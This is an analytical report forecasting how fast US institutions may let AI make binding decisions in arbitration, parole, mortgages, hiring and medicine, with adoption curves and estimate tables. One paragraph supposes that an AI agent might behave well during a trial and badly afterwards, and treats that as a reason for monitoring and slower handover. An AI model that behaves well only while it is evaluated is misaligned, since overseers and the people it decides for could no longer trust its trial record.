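In arbitration, two sides agree to settle a dispute privately and accept an arbitrator's decision, so a machine's authority could come from the consent of everyone it binds. The most prominent attempt is the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, launched in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The system summarises their arguments, lets them correct the summaries and drafts an award. A human arbitrator can revise the draft and issues the final award. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

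Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association advertises cases that are 20 to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but it can have based those figures on few finished cases. Consent is hard to get once a dispute has begun, since a party that benefits from delay has no reason to choose a faster process. Companies could agree in advance by writing AI arbitration into their contracts, but those contracts may take years to produce disputes.

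Courts may not enforce an AI arbitrator's decision even if both parties agreed to use one. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes the law professor Amy Schmitz, who doubts that US courts would enforce an award that no human had signed. In January 2026 California's Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators delegating decisions to generative AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that an award was set aside in Canada because the arbitrator relied on AI too heavily. So far, then, AI arbitration amounts to advice for parties who agree to use it, and very few have agreed.

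Tennis has gone much further. From 2006, players at major tournaments could appeal to a camera system when they thought a line judge was wrong. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with such a system. When an operator switched it off by mistake during a match that year, the organisers apologised and made it impossible to switch off by hand, but they did not bring back the judges. Players had by then seen cameras used to correct human errors for almost two decades, whereas Robodebt used a machine to accuse people, who then had to find a human to correct its mistakes. A ball is either in or out, so tennis is a poor guide to parole decisions, but machines may also gain acceptance in benefits or insurance if they are first used for appeals against human decisions.

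People also accept AI more readily when they dislike the human alternative. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that pointing out the flaws of human decision-makers makes AI seem less problematic, even when the AI may still be biased. The researchers warn that promoters of AI could exploit this instead of showing that their system is fair. The same effect may have helped parole scores spread in the 1970s, when critics were attacking parole boards.

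People are more cautious about machine decisions when the stakes are high, but having a choice can overcome that caution. Waymo's passengers trust a machine with their lives because they can see how it drives and take another taxi next time. Other road users never agreed to share the road with it, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted on their behalf when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Prisoners and benefit claimants can't choose another provider, so their acceptance depends much more on whether they can appeal to someone who can change both the decision and the rule behind it.

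## Estimating the pace

Parole boards took decades to adopt risk scores, while mortgage lenders adopted underwriting software within a few years. Both tools grew out of scorecards that added up points for facts about a person, so the technology explains little of the difference. A forecast for AI therefore depends heavily on whether the decision is more like granting parole or approving a mortgage.

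### Fitting a curve to parole

A new practice often spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt it. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of institutions that have adopted the practice by year t, t0 is the year in which the share reaches half, and k sets the speed. We can estimate k from the shares at two dates by converting each share to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and dividing the rise by the number of years between them. When the share grows from 10% to 90%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9 and the log odds rise by 4.39. This takes 4.39/k years, which we call the spread time.

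According to Harcourt, two of the 50 states (4%) used statistical prediction in parole decisions in 1961. By Gross's figures, 27 did in 2004. Twelve states no longer paroled new cases by then, so the share was 27 of the remaining 38, or 71%. The log odds rose from −3.18 to 0.90 in 43 years, which makes k about 0.095 and the spread time about 46 years, from 10% in 1971 to 90% in 2017.

The counts are rough. Some of the 27 states may have been among the twelve that had given up parole. If the 2004 share is calculated out of all 50 states, it is only 54% and the spread time is 57 years. Counting one more state in 1961 would lengthen the 46-year estimate to 52 years.

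Any two points fit a logistic curve exactly, so testing the curve requires other data. Ruhland, Rhine and colleagues (2016), in *The Continuing Leverage of Releasing Authorities*, report surveys of parole boards that are independent of these counts:

| Year | Boards using a risk tool | 46-year curve | 57-year curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 48% | 42% | 30% |
| 2008 | 73% | 78% | 62% |
| 2015 | 90% | 87% | 73% |

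The 46-year curve fits much better, as expected, because both the curve and the surveys mostly leave out states without an active board. The 1991 and 2015 survey figures alone also give a spread time of 46 years. That agreement is partly luck, since the same boards didn't necessarily answer each survey. California and Illinois, two of the earliest adopters, were among the four authorities that reported no risk tool in 2015, so adoption isn't always permanent.

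The curve would have been useless to a forecaster in 1961. Illinois was the only adopter among the 48 states in 1933, and only one other state had followed by 1961. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a spread time of 183 years, about four times too long. Binding AI decisions in medicine and parole are now at a similarly early stage, so their slow start is weak evidence of how fast they will spread later.

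The parole curve also measures only whether boards consult risk scores. When Ruhland and colleagues asked board chairs to rank 17 factors, the 29 who answered put the risk score fifth, behind the nature of the crime, its severity, the criminal record and conduct in prison. Only 17 of 39 authorities used guidelines or similar tools to structure their release decisions. Rieger and Serin (2024), in *Parole Decision-Making and Empirical Practice*, likewise found that most of the 62 board members they surveyed weighed a risk tool alongside other factors. Nobody can fit a curve to binding scores in parole, because after 90 years Louisiana's reported cut-off is almost the only example.

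### The same calculation for mortgages

Fannie Mae's software handled 9% of the loans it bought in 1997 and 56% in 2000. Freddie Mac's share rose from 22% to 56% over the same period. Logistic curves fitted to these figures rise from 10% to 90% in about five years for Fannie Mae and nine for Freddie Mac. But the curves predict 87% for Fannie Mae and 78% for Freddie Mac in 2002, when both were at 60%.

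The simple logistic curve assumes that everyone adopts eventually. Replacing the 1 in its numerator with a lower ceiling removes that assumption. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems handled around two thirds of US mortgages in 2023, so the share has apparently changed little in two decades. With a ceiling of two thirds, the time taken to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling falls to about four years for Fannie Mae and six for Freddie Mac.

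Before it let some large lenders use other systems, Freddie Mac expected use of its software to settle at 80 to 85%. Even with excellent data on its own product, the company misjudged the ceiling, and anyone forecasting AI has much less evidence.

Automated underwriting spread more slowly among government-insured loans. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market* reports that officials expected software to handle 40% of Federal Housing Administration loans, up from 29.9% in 2000. If that forecast was for 2001, the spread time was about ten years.

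Raw counts of automated decisions would have been a misleading measure of how quickly authority was being handed over, because they also rise with demand. According to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003*, Freddie Mac's system assessed 38,248 loans in 1995, 2.07 million in 1998 and 9.5 million in 2003. The total rose 16% in 2003 because homeowners were rushing to refinance, although the software's share of Freddie Mac's purchases had already levelled off. The number of decisions an AI company says it has handled is a poor guide for the same reason.

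The spread time was about 46 years in parole and between four and ten years in mortgages. The choice between these two records affects the estimate far more than any dispute about the counts.

### Is AI in the same class as a scorecard?

An AI agent differs from a table of points in several ways, so people who expect a fast handover can object that neither record applies. Most of these differences point towards a faster handover, but not all do, and some matter in only a few fields.

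One factor in the pace is the size of AI's advantage over experts. The old formulas were typically about 10% more accurate than experts, whereas in a study Microsoft published in October 2026, its diagnostic system got 80% of simulated emergency cases right and doctors got 47%. A hospital would find a gap that large hard to ignore. In parole and hiring, the effect on pace is probably small, because people's behaviour is hard to predict and a better model may have little room to improve on a simple score.

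AI can also read unstructured material such as letters, case notes and bank statements. This may increase the share of decisions that can be handed over, as well as the speed of the handover. Mortgage software couldn't assess applicants with little or no credit history and took no account of rent or utility payments, according to Credit Slips, and in 2006 people still typically underwrote the riskier subprime loans. A language model could process many of those applications.

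A score has no effect until someone acts on it, and everyone who has to act can refuse. Kentucky's judges refused in most cases. An AI agent that issues the prescription or sends the letter itself removes that opportunity, so changes in the formal rules should take effect sooner.

The most important difference between a formula and an agent is probably the labour saved, since a formula replaces only the final judgement, while an agent might do nearly all the work on a case. Agents' ability to read files and take action matters mainly because it produces this saving, so counting all three separately would overstate the argument for a fast handover.

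Falling AI prices speed up delegation less than one might expect. Cheaper AI makes delegation more attractive, but an institution that expects a better and cheaper system next year has a reason to wait. The price of the model is also only part of the total cost, as early users of mortgage software found.

The mortgage record suggests that opacity will slow the handover less than many people assume. Lenders used both companies' software without seeing the rules. Foote and colleagues report that the companies didn't publish even limited information about their scoring until mid-2000, and by that year the software was handling more than half of their purchases. Opacity matters more where people can demand reasons, but even there, 19 of 37 parole authorities told Ruhland and colleagues that prisoners couldn't contest their risk scores.

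Finally, an AI agent might behave well during a trial and badly afterwards, which even an inaccurate scorecard or parole table can't do. This possibility makes a good trial record weaker evidence of safety, and institutions need monitoring that they never needed for a table. One serious incident could also make many users of the same model withdraw its authority at once. These risks lengthen the estimated time to handover most for decisions that are hard to undo.

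We can turn these arguments into a number by multiplying the parole spread time by a factor for each difference. The factors are guesses, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Difference from the old formulas | Multiply the spread time by |
|---|---|
| Larger advantage over people | 0.8 |
| Labour saved by reading files and acting on them | 0.4 |
| Falling cost | 0.9 |
| Opacity | 1.25 |
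| Possible misbehaviour | 1.25 |
| All together | 0.45 |

This cuts the estimate from 46 years to about 21. Someone who thinks saving labour matters little to a public body could use 0.7 for it instead of 0.4 and get 36 years.

The mortgage record needs less adjustment, because underwriting software already saved a lot of labour and came from companies that didn't need the underwriters' consent. For professions that control their own decisions, 21 years is probably too short an estimate, because it starts from how long boards took to begin consulting a score, and giving up the final say is a bigger step.

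### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts mostly concern what AI will be able to do or how much people will use it, not whether people or AI systems will decide individual cases. The large survey closest to this question is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

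One question asked experts what percentage of US work hours would be assisted by generative AI, as estimated by a future version of a St. Louis Fed study or a similar study. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market page on the same question, lists the experts' median forecasts from before November 2025 as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. On a logistic curve with no ceiling below 100%, those forecasts imply a spread time of 13 years, with half of all work hours assisted by about 2035. Traders gave a 20% chance to "Other", which apparently means more than half of all hours by 2030, though very little money was at stake.

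An hour counts as assisted even if the AI only rewords an email, so these forecasts concern consultation at most. In a LEAP question closer to delegation, respondents forecast the first year in which at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more, in 2025 dollars. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, said 2033, and the public said 2031.

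Five people can't approve all the routine decisions of an ordinary company worth $10 billion. A five-person company worth that much would probably have handed most of those decisions to AI systems, unless contractors made them or its value lay in a single asset. Three such companies would show that extreme delegation can work commercially, but they wouldn't show that many other companies had adopted it.

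Experts have often underestimated what AI will be able to do. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute had published the survey results, although one reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15. These misses don't show that experts also underestimate adoption, and Freddie Mac's forecast overestimated adoption of its software.

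People often cite a survey of AI researchers as evidence of a long delay between capability and use. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, the researchers gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

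The 69-year gap between the task and occupation dates mainly shows how sensitive such answers are to wording, since an occupation consists of tasks and the two dates should be close together. The gap isn't an estimate of how long institutions will take to hand over work, because respondents were told in both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption. The survey also predates much of AI's recent progress.

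The Forecasting Research Institute also revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed a wording error about a question that asked panellists to predict other people's later judgement rather than the outcome itself. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, on the forecasting platform Metaculus, presents combined forecasts about the automation of labour. Those forecasts can't settle how quickly AI systems will gain decision authority either, since a firm can cut most of its staff and keep a few people to approve every decision.

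### Estimates for binding decisions

With no direct forecasts to borrow, an estimate needs three inputs for each type of decision. F is the year in which AI reaches a tenth of its eventual share of cases, S is the spread time from there to nine tenths, and C is the ceiling. The share of cases that AI settles in year t is then

C / (1 + exp(−(4.39/S)(t − F − S/2)))

Suppose that F is 2032, S is ten years and the ceiling C is 80%. AI would then decide about 23% of cases in 2035 and 40%, half the ceiling, in 2037.

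The estimates in this table are judgements made for this report. They give the share of cases in the United States in which a decision takes effect without any person making it. Each range runs from a slow scenario to a fast one and should contain the true share about four times in five, provided AI keeps improving and no catastrophe or general ban intervenes.

| Decision | Slow case (F, S, C) | Fast case (F, S, C) | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
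|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening of job applicants | 2012, 46 years, 60% | 2016, 21 years, 90% | 23–61% | 30–77% | 43–88% |
| Routine prescriptions | 2038, 21 years, 40% | 2032, 10 years, 80% | 1–4% | 2–23% | 13–78% |
| Final choice in hiring | 2045, 46 years, 20% | 2032, 21 years, 50% | 1–3% | 1–9% | 2–31% |
| Treatment of serious illness | 2045, 46 years, 20% | 2034, 10 years, 50% | About 1% | 1–7% | 2–47% |
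| Release on parole | 2045, 46 years, 10% | 2032, 21 years, 30% | 0–2% | 0–5% | 1–19% |

Job screening has the widest range for 2030 because nobody knows the current figure. The two cases imply that software already decides between 18% and 43% of applications without a person reading them, which is well within the range of estimates from employer surveys. Recruiters have little desire to take this work back, so the upper limit depends mainly on courts and regulators.

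AI systems currently decide almost no routine prescriptions, but companies can sell the service directly to patients, and Utah has waived the rules without the medical profession's agreement. In the fast case, other states copy Utah within a few years. In the slow case, most wait for evidence about how patients fare when no doctor checks the prescriptions.

In the fast case for serious illness, the handover starts late but spreads quickly, because hospitals could change their practice within a decade if courts began to treat ignoring AI as negligent. The 2045 range is wide because that change may never happen.

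Managers face no such legal reversal over the final choice in hiring. They enjoy making that choice, and their employers can rarely tell how well they make it. Parole has the lowest limit on how much authority will be handed to AI, because a better risk score doesn't settle how much punishment is enough and no rival board can take the cases away.

Ordinary mortgage approvals don't fit the table because the steep rise in their automation ended more than 20 years ago. Software may already make the final decision on about half of them. A reasonable range for that share is 50 to 70% in 2030 and 60 to 90% in 2045, depending on whether AI can take over the files that today's systems send to an underwriter.

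### Estimates for defaults and advice

There is no historical curve for defaults, so the ranges for weaker grades of delegation are based only on judgement. Each grade includes the stronger ones, and the parole ranges count ordinary risk scores as well as newer AI.

| Decision | Default or binding: 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | At least consulted: 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening of job applicants | 35–75% | 45–85% | 55–95% | 65–95% | 75–98% | 85–99% |
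| Routine prescriptions | 3–15% | 8–50% | 35–90% | 30–70% | 55–95% | 85–99% |
| Final choice in hiring | 2–10% | 4–25% | 10–55% | 40–80% | 60–95% | 80–99% |
| Treatment of serious illness | 2–10% | 5–30% | 15–70% | 45–85% | 70–97% | 90–99% |
| Release on parole | 1–6% | 2–12% | 5–35% | 85–97% | 85–98% | 85–99% |

Consultation spreads fastest because a doctor or manager can start using AI without anyone else's permission, and it doesn't change who makes the final decision. Defaults should spread much faster than binding decisions because a person remains formally responsible for the result, which satisfies many laws and, in experiments, much of the public.

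The default columns are the most useful starting point for readers who care about real authority, since a default that reviewers rarely override is binding in practice. Some cases in which people formally only consult AI also belong in those columns, but no public data supports a good estimate of how many.

### Signs that should change the estimates

| Observable sign | How to change the estimates |
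|---|---|
| Utah lets AI renew prescriptions without prior approval, publishes good results for patients, and several states copy it | Favour the fast case for routine prescriptions |
| Utah ends its pilots, or no other state follows by 2029 | Favour the slow case for routine prescriptions |
| A court holds a doctor negligent for ignoring an AI's correct advice | Favour the fast case for serious illness |
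| Malpractice insurers charge less when AI decides alone than when a doctor reviews each case | Raise both medical estimates |
| Workday loses in court and employers go back to reading applications | Lower the ceiling for job screening |
| A state orders its parole board to release low-scoring prisoners, and the board rarely finds an exception | Favour the fast case for parole |
| The automated share of mortgages rises well above two thirds | Raise the ceilings generally, because AI is coping with difficult files |
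| Audits in a field find that most human overrides make decisions worse | Raise the default and binding estimates for that field |
| A fault in one widely used model leads many institutions to restore human decisions | Lengthen the spread times |
| AI assists 18% of US work hours well before 2030 | Raise only the estimates for consultation |

How far a sign should move the forecast depends on how much more likely it is in the fast case than in the slow one. Suppose a reader considers the two cases for routine prescriptions equally likely, which puts the expected binding share in 2035 at about 13%. Several states then copy Utah, which the reader thinks was three times as likely in the fast case. The odds become three to one in favor of the fast case, and the expected share rises to about 18%.
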